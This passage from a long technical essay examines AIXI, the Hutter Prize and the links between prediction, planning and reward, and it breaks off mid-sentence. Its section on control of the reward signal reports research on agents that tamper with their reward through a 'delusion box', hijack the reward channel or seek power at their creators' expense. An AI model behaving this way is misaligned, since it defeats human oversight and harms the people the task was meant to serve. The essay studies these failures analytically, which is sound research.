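Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They extended the result to agents that give later rewards less weight. Such an agent can still get arbitrarily close to the best discounted value, because rewards far enough in the future hardly count, but no algorithm can always tell whether that value is just above a threshold or exactly on it.

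All these theorems describe the worst case. A doctor may face an easy instance in which one test provides all the information needed. But if the usual conjectures are true, the theorems imply that no fast planner works for every model an accurate predictor might supply.

### Which half of AIXI is incomputable

Prediction is harder than planning if we ignore running time and consider only what a program can compute at all. Leike and Hutter show that in a known, computable environment, a program can always find an action whose value is within any chosen margin of the best. The program computes the expectimax tree deep enough that all later rewards total less than half that margin.

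Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.02, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99. The agent then has to look 459 steps ahead. With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, the tree has about 10^276 endings. No physical computer could finish this calculation, although it is finite.

The Solomonoff predictor isn't computable even in this weak sense. For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs it and always prints the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, even though the program is barely longer than the predictor itself. The Solomonoff predictor would learn the sequence after a limited number of mistakes, so it differs from every computable predictor.

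Leike and Hutter use a similar construction to prove that AIXI isn't computable on any reference machine. If it were, an environment could simulate it, give a reward of 0 while the agent matched the simulation, and give a reward of 1 forever after any departure. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy. But the true environment keeps at least its prior weight, so AIXI would also expect a fixed positive reward from departing. Eventually departing would have the higher expected reward, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI's policy is optimal under ξ.

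A program can still approximate the Solomonoff predictor's probabilities by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Its estimates converge, but it cannot determine how close they are. Quantities like these are called limit computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) classifies several versions of the predictor this way, and Leike and Hutter's paper on AIXI allows a comparison with planning.

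| What the agent needs | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| A nearly best action when μ is known and computable | Compute it |
| An exactly best action when μ is known and computable | Approach it in the limit |
| The Solomonoff predictor's probability for the next symbol | Approach it in the limit |
| A nearly best action under ξ with a finite horizon | Approach it in the limit |
| A nearly best action under ξ with an infinite horizon, as Hutter originally defined it | On some reference machines, not even approach it |

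Exactly best actions are harder to find than nearly best ones because two actions may have the same value. If the estimates of both keep changing around 0.5, a program that always picks the higher one may switch between them forever. When μ is known, the program can treat the actions as tied until it has proof of a difference, so its choice eventually settles. This method isn't available with ξ because the estimates have no known margin of error. Hutter claimed in 2003 that a program's outputs would converge to AIXI's exact action, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) also calls AIXI's actions limit computable. The later results support these claims only for nearly best actions.

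The infinite horizon causes trouble because some programs in ξ stop producing percepts. Hutter's original definition counted only rewards in futures that continue forever. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another brings 0.01, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under that definition the agent chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter changed the definition to count every reward the agent receives, which makes nearly best actions limit computable for an infinite horizon too. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018) adds an agent that is limit computable and whose average shortfall also tends to zero.

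Replacing ξ with a known, computable μ therefore makes near-optimal planning computable. The incomputability comes from the predictor ξ, although planning still requires vastly more computation than prediction alone.

### AIXItl

Hutter tried to make AIXI computable by limiting its programs to a length of l bits and a running time of t. At first he limited only the predictor and kept expectimax. This requires time of order

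(actions × percepts)^m × 2^l × t

for each step. In a game of guessing the next bit, planning changes the time by only about a factor of two, because each guess affects only its own reward. In chess, the same factor is Shannon's 10^120. Hutter concluded that such an agent would be useless in practice even without the factor of 2^l.

AIXItl avoids building the tree by choosing among complete agent programs, which can plan by any method within their time limit. At each step, every program outputs a proposed action and an estimate of the expected future reward under ξ.

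AIXItl first generates every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps only programs of at most l bits that are proven never to overestimate their expected reward. On each step, it runs them all and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. If a program runs longer than time t, its estimate counts as 0.

Suppose three programs each propose a chess move and estimate its expected reward. One proposes a pawn move with an estimate of 0.4, another a knight move with 0.6, and the third a queen sacrifice with 0.9. If only the third program lacks a proof that it never overestimates its expected reward, AIXItl moves the knight, even if the sacrifice would win.

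Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well as any program it accepts, but the theorem compares only the expected rewards they can justify. It doesn't show that AIXItl receives more reward than every such program, and it doesn't cover programs that act well but can't justify their actions. Hutter doubts that very capable programs would have no justification at all, but admits that they might be unable to turn it into a good estimate of reward in reasonable time. He also points out that AIXItl may switch programs in the middle of a plan, which is like having a new chess player take over a stranger's game.

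To include every program the size of *1K ZX Chess*, l has to be 5,376, which makes the factor of 2^l in AIXItl's running time about 10^1618, far more than the number of lines in the complete chess tree. AIXItl is this slow because it searches through programs instead of moves, which lets it handle any environment for which a suitable program exists. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Hutter found a way to remove the factor of 2^l, but only by adding an even larger fixed amount of computation.

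### Learning to plan by predicting

A defender of prediction might reply that an agent can learn to plan by learning to predict good actions. Mahoney's imitation machine does this with human actions, but an agent can also generate its own examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess this way. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hutter admires it for rediscovering famous openings within hours, without opening books or endgame tables.

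AlphaZero is given the exact rules, so it starts with a perfect model of the game. A neural network suggests promising moves and predicts who will win. AlphaZero uses both to search ahead, and the search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. It then trains the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the results of the games. The improved network guides the next searches, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

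This makes better planning a matter of better prediction, and the network's log loss on the chosen moves measures part of the progress. But the network learns to predict moves that a search has already improved, and without the search it would have much less to learn from. A compressor that modelled only the rules and the opponent's behaviour would have the same code length before and after AlphaZero's training, because the game has not changed.

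Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a theoretical version of the same idea. In the 2020 interview, Hutter had already mentioned an agent that predicts its own actions. Self-AIXI has a mixture of policies, ζ, which is separate from ξ. For each available action, the agent calculates the expected reward if it takes that action now and lets ζ choose all the later ones. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. ζ learns from each choice, so later calculations assume a better policy.

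Self-AIXI's formula keeps AIXI's first maximum over actions and replaces all later maxima with averages. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as replacing planning entirely with an interaction between the two models. It also suggests that people may plan similarly, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

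Averages are much easier to estimate than nested maxima. If the agent knows μ and total reward lies between 0 and 1, it can simulate 10,000 futures for each action and take the mean, without examining the whole tree. The typical error is at most 0.005, however long the horizon.

However, a small average error doesn't help if success is rare. Suppose a lock opens only after 30 correct choices between two buttons, and ζ still presses at random. After a correct first press, the chance of opening the lock is 1 in 2^29, or about one in 537 million. The search has to estimate this probability to choose the first button. An exact calculation would favour the correct one, but 10,000 simulations would almost certainly show no difference between the two.

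Self-AIXI can also choose badly because it mispredicts its own actions. Suppose pressing left ends a game with a reward of 0.3, while pressing right leads to a second choice, where right gives a reward of 1 and left gives 0. The agent knows these rules, but it has always pressed left, so ζ assigns left a probability of 0.9 at the second choice too. The expected reward for pressing right first is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is less than 0.3, so the agent presses left. It would press right at the second choice, but it never gets there, so the prediction is never corrected. Expectimax takes the maximum at the second choice, so it finds the reward of 1 immediately.

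Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under certain assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the mixture ζ must learn to predict the agent's real policy, so it must include that policy, a requirement called the grain of truth property. This is hard to achieve because the policy itself depends on the mixture. A mixture of all computable policies is unlikely to be enough, since Self-AIXI relies on the incomputable ξ.

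Two papers from 2025 address this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. When a definite answer would be contradictory, the oracle answers at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does too, and introduces a variant called a reflective universal inductor. Both papers make self-prediction consistent in theory, but neither provides a practical way to plan.

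The random actions that *A Model-Free Universal AI* adds to Self-AIXI can correct the mistake in the two-button game. If the agent picks a random button on 10 percent of its turns, it presses right first about once in 20 games. It then usually presses right again, which raises the probability ζ gives to a second right press. Once that probability is above 0.3, the agent starts pressing right first even when its action isn't random. But in the 30-button lock, random presses would hardly ever succeed.

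### Searching for programs and searching for actions

Prediction takes little compute when the agent has a fast program for μ, but finding that program can also require a huge search. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hutter describes a method that would eventually find the shortest program for any data by running all programs in parallel and keeping the shortest one that prints the data. There are 2^L possible programs of length L, and he calls the method completely impractical.

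One-way functions would make this search hard too. If they exist, a short program with a secret 256-bit key can generate a one-gigabyte file that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. The file's Kolmogorov complexity would be tiny, but we wouldn't expect any practical compressor to shrink it. The Solomonoff predictor would learn the pattern from little data, just as AIXI needs little data to break RSA, because neither has a time limit.

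A program is usually easier to check than a policy. To check a program, one runs it and compares its output with the file. Checking a policy means averaging over everything that might happen, and showing that it's the best means comparing it with every alternative. If a computer could quickly find any solution it can quickly check (the unlikely case known as P = NP), it could also quickly find the shortest program that prints a file within a set time. Nobody knows whether P = NP would also make planning with hidden information easy.

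Neither prediction nor planning is harder in every sense. Ideal prediction is incomputable, while near-optimal planning in a known environment is computable. But when the model is known and runs quickly, predicting the result of one course of action can take a fraction of a second even though finding the best course is computationally infeasible. The Hutter Prize limits computing time to 49 hours, or about 176 microseconds for each byte of enwik9, but all of that time goes into predicting the text rather than choosing actions.

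## Where the reward comes from

AIXI's formula ranks possible futures by the rewards in them, and those rewards come from outside the agent, as part of each percept. Without them, AIXI would have no basis for ranking a win above a loss in chess, even if it could search every line of play.

Hutter gave the reason for this arrangement in 2003. He wrote that people will eventually be the environment the agent deals with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) considered explaining the goal in words instead. That would work only with an agent that already understood language, and explanations achieve little even with a dog or a cat. AIXI learns tasks for reward much as dogs learn tricks for treats. It always maximizes reward, so in a narrow sense its goal never changes, but in a broader sense it can have almost any goal, depending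 on what the environment rewards.

In an example from Legg and Hutter, a player guesses how many heads two fair coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The coins show one head half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. In their framework, the environment includes the payout rule as well as the coins, so changing the rule changes the environment, even with the same coins.

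Legg-Hutter intelligence averages over all computable environments, so it covers a vast range of goals. The agent has to learn from its rewards which goal applies. Legg and Hutter point out that using rewards to convey the goal has a drawback in animal tests, because it mixes the ability to solve a task with the ability to work out what the task is.

### Reversing every reward

If the game instead pays a dollar for every wrong guess and nothing for a right one, each reward r becomes 1 − r. Guessing one head still wins half the time, but guessing none or two now wins three quarters of the time instead of one quarter, so one head is now the worst guess instead of the best.

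Recording a thousand rounds of the game takes about 1,500 bits under either rule. The number of heads takes 1.5 bits per round on average, and the reward takes none, because anyone who knows the rule can work it out from the guess and the coins.

Something similar holds for any history under the universal mixture ξ. Let h be a history, and let h′ be the same history with every reward r replaced by 1 − r. Adding a short routine that subtracts each reward from 1 turns any program that prints the percepts of h into one that prints those of h′. If the routine is c bits long, then

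ξ(h′) ≥ 2^-c × ξ(h), and so

log2(1/ξ(h′)) ≤ log2(1/ξ(h)) + c.

Running the routine twice restores the original rewards, so the inequality also holds with h and h′ swapped. The two code lengths therefore never differ by more than c bits, however long the history is. On an ordinary computer, c might be about a hundred bits.

If an agent lives for m steps and would collect a total of R under the old rewards, it collects m − R under the new ones, so the highest-value policy becomes the lowest-value one. A compression score doesn't show which of these two opposite goals an agent using that compressor would pursue.

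The reversal is incomplete when actions affect how long the agent lives. Suppose staying in a game brings 0.5 on each of ten steps, while quitting brings 0.9 once and ends the game. Staying earns 5 in total, so the agent stays. With reversed rewards, staying still earns 5 and quitting earns only 0.1, so the agent stays again. Replacing r with −r would bring back the earlier problem of an agent that prefers death to negative rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* adds that this change can also make the agent's value harder to compute, because a program can usually no longer approximate it from below.

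### Hutter's answers

In the 2020 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fridman asked whether an agent like AIXI could discover its own reward. Hutter said people often ask him where the rewards come from, and his answer depended on what the agent is for.

For a narrow task, the designer can fix the reward in advance. In chess, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss is enough. But Hutter warned that a plausible reward can produce absurd behaviour even in a task that looks simple. He gave the example of an elevator, which also appears in Richard Sutton's textbook on reinforcement learning. If the designer penalizes the time people spend waiting at the doors, the elevator picks everyone up and never lets them out. If the designer then also penalizes the time people spend inside, the elevator delivers its passengers but never fetches anyone from the top floor, because the trip wouldn't increase its total reward.

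For example, suppose the elevator plans two minutes ahead. Leaving one person on the top floor adds at most 120 seconds of waiting within that horizon. If fetching her would delay five other passengers by 40 seconds each, the trip adds 200 seconds, so the elevator leaves her there. Two minutes later, the same calculation gives the same result. A longer horizon would get her home, but neither that nor a better predictor would have helped the passengers trapped under the earlier reward. Better prediction would only have helped the elevator trap more of them.

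Hutter's second answer concerns a household robot that does all kinds of tasks. Its owner would reward it as it works, for example for doing the dishes well, and punish it for doing them badly. The manufacturer could train it beforehand and build in a reward for keeping its battery charged. Hutter expects this to work reasonably well as long as the robot stays below human level. At human level, he says, "it becomes critical". He compares the robot to a child, because rewards work well on small children but less well as they get older.

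Hutter also imagines a new species of machines that people send to develop another planet without giving them any rewards. One could define a built-in reward for maintaining and copying themselves, but he thinks this would be hard. It isn't clear, for instance, whether a copy would have to be exact. He prefers a reward for information gained, an idea he credits to Laurent Orseau.

### Knowledge as the goal

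*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes its agent as "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". The agent plans as AIXI does, but its goal is to explore its world, so it needs no teacher to give it rewards. This first agent worked only in deterministic environments, because noise distracted it. Orseau said in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that it might stare at a detuned television forever.

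Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by rewarding the agent for what it learns about which environment it is in. Let w(ν) be the current probability of environment ν. The expected information gain from one action a is

the sum, over all ν and all percepts e, of w(ν) × ν(e | h, a) × log2(ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)).

The logarithm is the number of extra bits that the mixture ξ needs to encode the percept, compared with a predictor that already knows ν. The agent therefore looks for percepts that its predictor still needs extra bits to encode. If it has two equally likely theories about whether a button turns on a lamp, pressing the button gains log2(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Watching a television that shows fair coin flips gains log2(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits, because ν and ξ both give each outcome probability 0.5.

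For this agent, better prediction is itself the goal, and researchers can prove more about it than about AIXI. Orseau and his co-authors show that, besides gaining counterfactual knowledge, it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, where it could learn nothing more. Leike and Hutter report that knowledge-seeking agents are asymptotically optimal, in a strong sense, in all deterministic computable environments. AIXI isn't, because it can settle for a familiar reward (the good enough effect). A knowledge-seeking agent has no such reward, so it never has to trade exploration against anything else.

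Jürgen Schmidhuber, in whose laboratory Hutter once worked, proposed a related reward called compression progress. An agent stores its history and improves its compressor, and its reward is the number of bits by which the compressed history shrinks. Ten thousand digits of π take about 33,000 bits until the agent recognizes them. If it then replaces them with a 1,000-bit program, it earns a reward of about 32,000 once, and nothing more for looking at the digits again. It earns nothing from noise, because no compressor can shrink it. Unlike the knowledge-seeking agent, Schmidhuber's can earn reward without observing anything new, by finding a pattern it had missed. The theorems about information gain don't apply to compression progress, which depends on how a particular compressor improves.

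Neither reward serves other goals reliably. Hutter gives the example of choosing between two medical treatments. If one cures 90 percent of patients and the other 20 percent, an agent that seeks only information would keep giving each treatment to about half the patients, and would cure about 55 percent of them. It would do this because the information it expects from one more patient depends mostly on how many have already had that treatment. The theorems guarantee that it will predict the cure rates well, but it has no reason to prefer a cure. One could let it explore first and then give its model to a planner that values cures, but that planner would need a reward.

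Hutter calls the knowledge-seeking agent a completely autonomous, optimal scientist. Somebody still chose its goal, though, and in pursuing that goal it would try to survive and might build helpers. Its idea of knowledge isn't entirely neutral either. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents software demonstrations of such agents, calls knowledge an objective quantity only "up to a choice of model class and prior".

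### Control of the reward signal

When a household robot's owner rewards it for clean dishes, the robot receives a signal. Washing up is one way to get that signal, but there may be others.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents modelled on AIXI that can alter their own inputs through what they called a delusion box. The true percept goes into the box, and the agent decides what comes out. An agent that maximizes reward sets the box to show the highest reward on every step. It then only has to prevent damage to its code, so under reasonable circumstances it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive.

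Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that tries to predict its percepts correctly. It can set the box to show the same percept forever and then predict it perfectly, with almost no log loss. Making good compression the agent's goal would therefore risk the same failure. Of the four agents they compared, only the knowledge-seeking one behaved completely as expected, because it learns nothing from percepts it wrote itself.

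The robot has more reason to tamper with its reward signal when it plans over a longer horizon. Suppose it earns 0.8 per step for washing up, and could earn 1 per step after spending 50 unrewarded steps gaining control of the signal. Washing up earns more over 100 steps (80 versus 50), but tampering earns more over 1,000 (950 versus 800). The robot also needs a good enough model of its surroundings to recognize that tampering is possible. Better prediction and better planning therefore both make tampering more likely, which may be why Hutter calls human reward critical for agents at human level.

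The value AIXI assigns to a policy counts whatever rewards arrive, so tampering with them isn't a mistake by AIXI's own standard. LessWrong's *Delusion Box* credits the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with arguing, before Ring and Orseau, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, because it eventually hijacks its reward. Hutter's own paper with Cole Wyeth, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose.

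Legg and Hutter had seen part of the difficulty in 2007. They wrote that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum reward forever, like a person taking drugs, and that their framework would then become meaningless. They thought a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly would be more accurate, but for simplicity they made this system part of the environment.

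A separate goal system can also be wrong. In 2017, Tom Everitt, Hutter, Orseau and others analysed agents whose observed reward sometimes differs from the true one, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. They showed that, without further assumptions, no agent can be sure of doing well. A high reading may mean that the dishes are clean or that the sensor is broken. If both explanations predict the same percepts, they have the same log loss, and more data of the same kind won't help distinguish them.

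Everitt and his colleagues suggested getting information about the reward from independent sources, such as a second person who inspects the kitchen. They also suggested choosing at random among situations with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. If 20 situations truly give 0.9 and a faulty sensor shows 1 in another where the true reward is 0, an agent that takes the highest gets nothing, while one that picks at random among all 21 gets about 0.86 on average. Choosing at random helps only if few of the high readings are faulty.

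### Utilities other than reward

Bill Hibbard proposed another approach in 2012, which replaces the reward signal with a utility function that the agent calculates from its own model of the world. A robot that values clean dishes would know from its model that covering a sensor doesn't clean any. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that a bad model causes simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

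Hibbard's proposal gives prediction a larger role, because an agent with a poor model would misjudge both the results of its actions and their value. But a designer still has to find the part of the model that represents clean dishes and assign it a value. A program that learned to compress its percepts might represent clean dishes in a form nobody recognizes.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives AIXI a more general goal. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function u that assigns a number to each complete history of actions and percepts, so the percepts no longer need to contain a reward. They prove that a best policy exists if u is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to its value.

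Without that condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent gets a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and taking it on step t earns 1 − 1/t. Waiting until step 10 earns 0.9 and waiting until step 100 earns 0.99, so the agent can always earn more by waiting one more step.

The designer also has to decide what it means when some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions. If it means death, the designer has to assign a utility to the history that ends there. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating it as complete ignorance about what comes next and assuming the worst case.

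The general utility function can express goals that a reward signal can't. For example, u could be zero for every history in which the agent opens its delusion box. But the designer would have to know which actions amount to opening it. And u still depends only on what the agent does and perceives, so two states of the kitchen that produce the same history get the same utility. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to goals that someone has already written down, but leave open how to find the right goal.

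### What a text predictor knows about goals

A defender of the prize could reply that a good enough predictor of human text already models what people want, because text is full of praise, complaints and instructions. Such a program should predict that a passenger would complain after an hour in an elevator, so the designer could use it to find the flaw in the reward before building anything. This would help, since the designer forgot something most people would mention if asked.

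But a program can represent a goal without pursuing it. To predict the record of a chess game, it has to model both players' attempts to win, but it doesn't try to win for either. Similarly, an AIXI agent given all of Wikipedia might learn that people ride elevators to get somewhere. If its reward depended only on how little time people wait at the doors, it would still keep them inside the elevator.

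Text could help such an agent guess what its reward will be. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests measuring an environment μ by K(μ|D), its complexity given background knowledge D, such as Wikipedia. Environments with familiar human goals would then get more weight. If a world that rewards harming patients takes ten more bits to describe than one that rewards curing them, the agent starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of curing, so it would need fewer rewards to learn its task. However, a single reward for harming a patient might overturn those odds, and AIXI would then pursue the new goal just as efficiently.

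An encyclopedia may also be a poor source for many of the goals a robot needs, because Wikipedia's writers rarely need to state that people don't want their plates broken. Legg and Hutter mention a criticism of compression tests that applies here, which is that a young child knows a lot about how to interact with the world, but this knowledge would be of little use in compressing an encyclopedia.

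To turn a text predictor into an agent that pursues human goals, someone has to specify whose wishes count and what to do when people disagree or ask for something they will regret. The agent then needs a way to score predicted outcomes by those wishes, and a planner or training process that favours the actions with the best scores. Mahoney's imitation machine avoids some of this work, because if it continues the diary of a conscientious nurse, it will write what such a nurse would do. Someone still has to choose whom it imitates, since it could also continue the diary of a poisoner.

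### Intelligence and usefulness

Legg-Hutter intelligence counts whatever reward the environment gives, so choosing the right reward isn't part of intelligence by Hutter's definition. The elevator that never lets anyone out does perfectly well in the environment its designer created. A robot that takes over its own reward signal also does perfectly well, if its environment allows it. Intelligence does include finding out what the environment rewards and which actions bring about that reward, and better prediction helps with both.

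Reversing the rewards therefore doesn't undermine the claim that compression is closely related to intelligence in Hutter's sense. But it matters if we expect an intelligent machine to be useful, as Hutter does. In 2003, he wrote that AI systems should have the goal of being useful to humans, and that AIXI was supposed to solve the problem that we usually don't know the utility function in advance. AIXI solves this problem only for the agent, which can learn from its rewards, while the people who give the rewards still have to know what to reward.

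## How much better action a better predictor buys

An agent with a sensible reward and a capable planner still relies on its predictor, so a better predictor should earn it more reward. Because the Hutter Prize pays for each byte saved, Hutter's argument depends on each saved bit earning the agent some reward. In repeated betting, we can calculate exactly how much each bit earns.

### Betting at fixed odds

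Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied a gambler who reinvests all winnings in one bet after another. Before each event, the gambler divides the whole of her money among the possible outcomes, putting a fraction b(x) on outcome x. If x happens, every euro on x pays o(x) euros and she loses the rest, so her wealth changes by a factor of b(x) × o(x). If she starts with one euro, taking logarithms of the product of these factors gives

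log2(final wealth) = the sum of log2 o(x) − the sum of log2(1/b(x)),

where both sums run over the outcomes that occurred. The first sum depends only on the odds and the outcomes. If she stakes her money in proportion to her predicted probabilities, the second sum is her predictor's code length for the outcomes. A rival who bets on the same events at the same odds, with a code length one bit shorter, therefore ends up with exactly twice as much money. This is true of every sequence of outcomes, and not only on average.

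Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses, and bets pay even money, so o is 2. A gambler who gives heads a probability of 0.9 has a code length of 4.69 bits and turns one euro into 2^(10−4.69), or €39.67. An overconfident gambler who gives heads 0.99 has a code length of 6.77 bits and finishes with €9.35. A gambler who puts half on each side has a code length of ten bits and finishes with one euro.

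Kelly's own result concerns a gambler who receives tips. If the gambler bets on tosses of a fair coin and the tips are right nine times in ten, each tip carries 0.531 bits of information about the toss. At fair odds, the gambler's money can grow in the long run by a factor of at most 2^0.531, or about 1.44, per bet.

Whether a bit has a fixed value depends on the gambler's goal. Staking money in proportion to the probabilities maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. If the reward is the money itself, an agent that maximizes expected reward should put everything on heads every time. Over ten tosses with a true probability of 0.9, this brings an expected €357, compared with €141 for proportional stakes, although the agent has a 65 percent chance of losing everything. An agent that wrongly believes the probability is 0.99 would make the same bets, so a better predictor would not increase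 its expected reward. There is a good case for using the logarithm in a long series of bets, because *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* proves that maximizing the expected log return at each stage is asymptotically optimal however the market behaves.

The odds also have to stay the same when the predictor improves. If a bookmaker offers odds of 1/q(x), where q is his own prediction, the logarithm of the gambler's final wealth is his code length minus hers, so she can't profit once he adopts her predictor. Her bets must not affect the events, and she must see every outcome whatever she bets on. She must also bet on every symbol she predicts and be able to adjust her stakes to the smallest change in probability.

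Most decisions are coarser. In the earlier umbrella example, the agent should carry an umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above 0.2. If the true probability is 0.9, improving the forecast from 0.6 to 0.9 saves 0.33 bits a day but doesn't reduce the expected loss, because the agent takes the umbrella either way. If the true probability is 0.21, improving the forecast from 0.19 to 0.21 saves only 0.0018 bits a day but reduces the expected loss by 0.01, because the agent now takes the umbrella.

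### From excess bits to lost reward

For other tasks, a nearly perfect predictor is guaranteed to lead to nearly perfect decisions. Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy π for m steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 on each. For a complete history h, μ(h) is the true probability of the percepts, and ρ(h) is the probability the agent's model gives them. The expected excess code length D is the average, under μ, of log2(μ(h)/ρ(h)). This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the percepts using ρ instead of μ.

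Both μ(h) and ρ(h) are products of one probability for each step, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over steps. By this chain rule, D is the total of the expected excess on each step. Pinsker's inequality then limits how far the model can be wrong about any event, such as the agent collecting more than 50 in total. The true probability and the model's probability differ by at most

δ = √(D × ln 2 / 2).

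The total reward lies between 0 and m. The most damaging error of this size moves a probability of δ from histories that bring nothing to histories that bring m, which changes the expected total by m × δ. The model therefore misjudges the policy's value by at most

m × √(D × ln 2 / 2).

With 100 steps and an excess of 0.001 bits a step, D is 0.1 and the error is at most 18.6 out of 100. If the agent uses the model to choose between policies, it may overrate the policy it picks by 18.6 and underrate the best one by the same amount. The policy it picks can therefore be up to 37.2 worse than the best one.

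Losses close to this limit can occur. Suppose a patient will take one of two drugs for 100 days, and a drug that works brings a reward of 1 per day. The first drug works for 68 percent of patients and the second for 32 percent, but the model gives both 50 percent. Whichever drug the patient takes, the model's total excess is 0.096 bits, all from the day the patient learns whether the drug works. The model's estimate of expected total reward is off by 18 for each drug. Because the two estimates are equal, an agent using the model may pick the second drug, which loses 36 in expected reward. The bound is 36.4.

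Because of the square root, halving the possible error requires cutting the excess to a quarter. The excess would have to be below 0.000003 bits a step to bring the possible error down to 1 out of 100. These figures, for an excess of 0.001 bits a step, show that the guarantee also weakens quickly as the horizon grows.

| Steps | Total excess in bits | Largest error in a policy's total reward |
|---|---|---|
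| 10 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 589 |
| 2,885 | 2.885 | 2,885 |

Once the total excess reaches 2.885 bits, the bound allows the model to be wrong about everything. The Solomonoff predictor's total excess can be as high as K(μ) bits, which could easily be thousands, so the bound guarantees nothing for an agent that has just begun to learn. It becomes useful only after the predictor has made most of its mistakes. In weather forecasting, where a wrong decision affects only one day, the earlier bounds were much better because the total loss is just the sum of the daily losses.

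The excess D also depends on the policy, because different actions lead to different percepts. The model has to be accurate both under the policy the agent picks and under the better one it might reject. Its predictions for the rejected policy are counterfactual, so the agent's own history may never correct them.

A low average excess on training data doesn't guarantee good action either, because the model can still be badly wrong about the only actions worth taking. Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices between two buttons, and a model learns from random presses. Only about one attempt in a million opens the lock. If the model gives the correct sequence a 50 percent chance of working and is right about all the others, its excess on the correct sequence is one bit, which adds only about 0.000001 bits to its average excess per attempt.

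### A thousand bits of scenery

But a large excess doesn't have to lead to bad decisions. A model can even compress much worse than another and act much better.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step. The right button gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. The agent then sees 1,000 bits of scenery and one bit that indicates which button was right. The scenery and the button bit each follow a pattern that a program could learn, but neither helps to predict the other.

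Model A predicts the scenery perfectly but guesses the decisive bit, so it needs one bit a step to encode the agent's percepts. Model B predicts the decisive bit perfectly but guesses the scenery, so it needs 1,000 bits a step. A compresses better, but an agent using A presses the right button only half the time, while one using B always does. Over 100 steps, A needs 100 bits and its agent earns a total reward of about 50, while B needs 100,000 bits and its agent earns 100.

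A less extreme version of this example is closer to the conditions of the prize. Suppose a compressor needs 100 bits per step, one for the decisive bit and 99 for scenery it hasn't learned to predict. Learning to predict any one of these bits shrinks the compressed data by one percent, the smallest improvement Hutter pays for. The agent's reward doubles if that bit is the decisive one, but otherwise the agent still presses buttons at random.

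In Hutter's defense, the ideal compressor learns both patterns. Each wrong guess about the decisive bit wastes at least one bit, and the Solomonoff predictor wastes only a limited number of bits in total, so it makes only a limited number of wrong guesses, however long the agent runs. But practical compressors have limited time and memory, and one with room for only one of the two patterns would get a far better score by learning the scenery.

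Hutter also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which bits are irrelevant. His example, in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, is typing errors that swap y and z, which depend on the writer's keyboard and therefore on the country. These errors may correlate with the subject of the article, and a compressor that found the correlation would have learned something about the writers. He adds that storing what looks like noise today does no harm and lets someone reconsider it later.

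That is a good reason to keep the data, but an agent using model B could store the scenery uncompressed, without being able to predict it, and study it when it became relevant. The case for A is stronger if the goal may change before the agent has time to study the data. If someone picked one of the 1,001 bits at random and made it determine which button gives the reward, an agent using A would act perfectly in 1,000 cases out of 1,001, and an agent using B in only one. B is better only if the designer already knows what the agent will need. Hutter defines intelligence as success in a wide range of environments, and by that standard A may well be the better model.

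### Models that are right only about value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model needs when its use is known. Their agent always sees the current state of its environment. To evaluate a policy, it starts with a rough value v for every state and repeatedly replaces the value of each state with the expected value of

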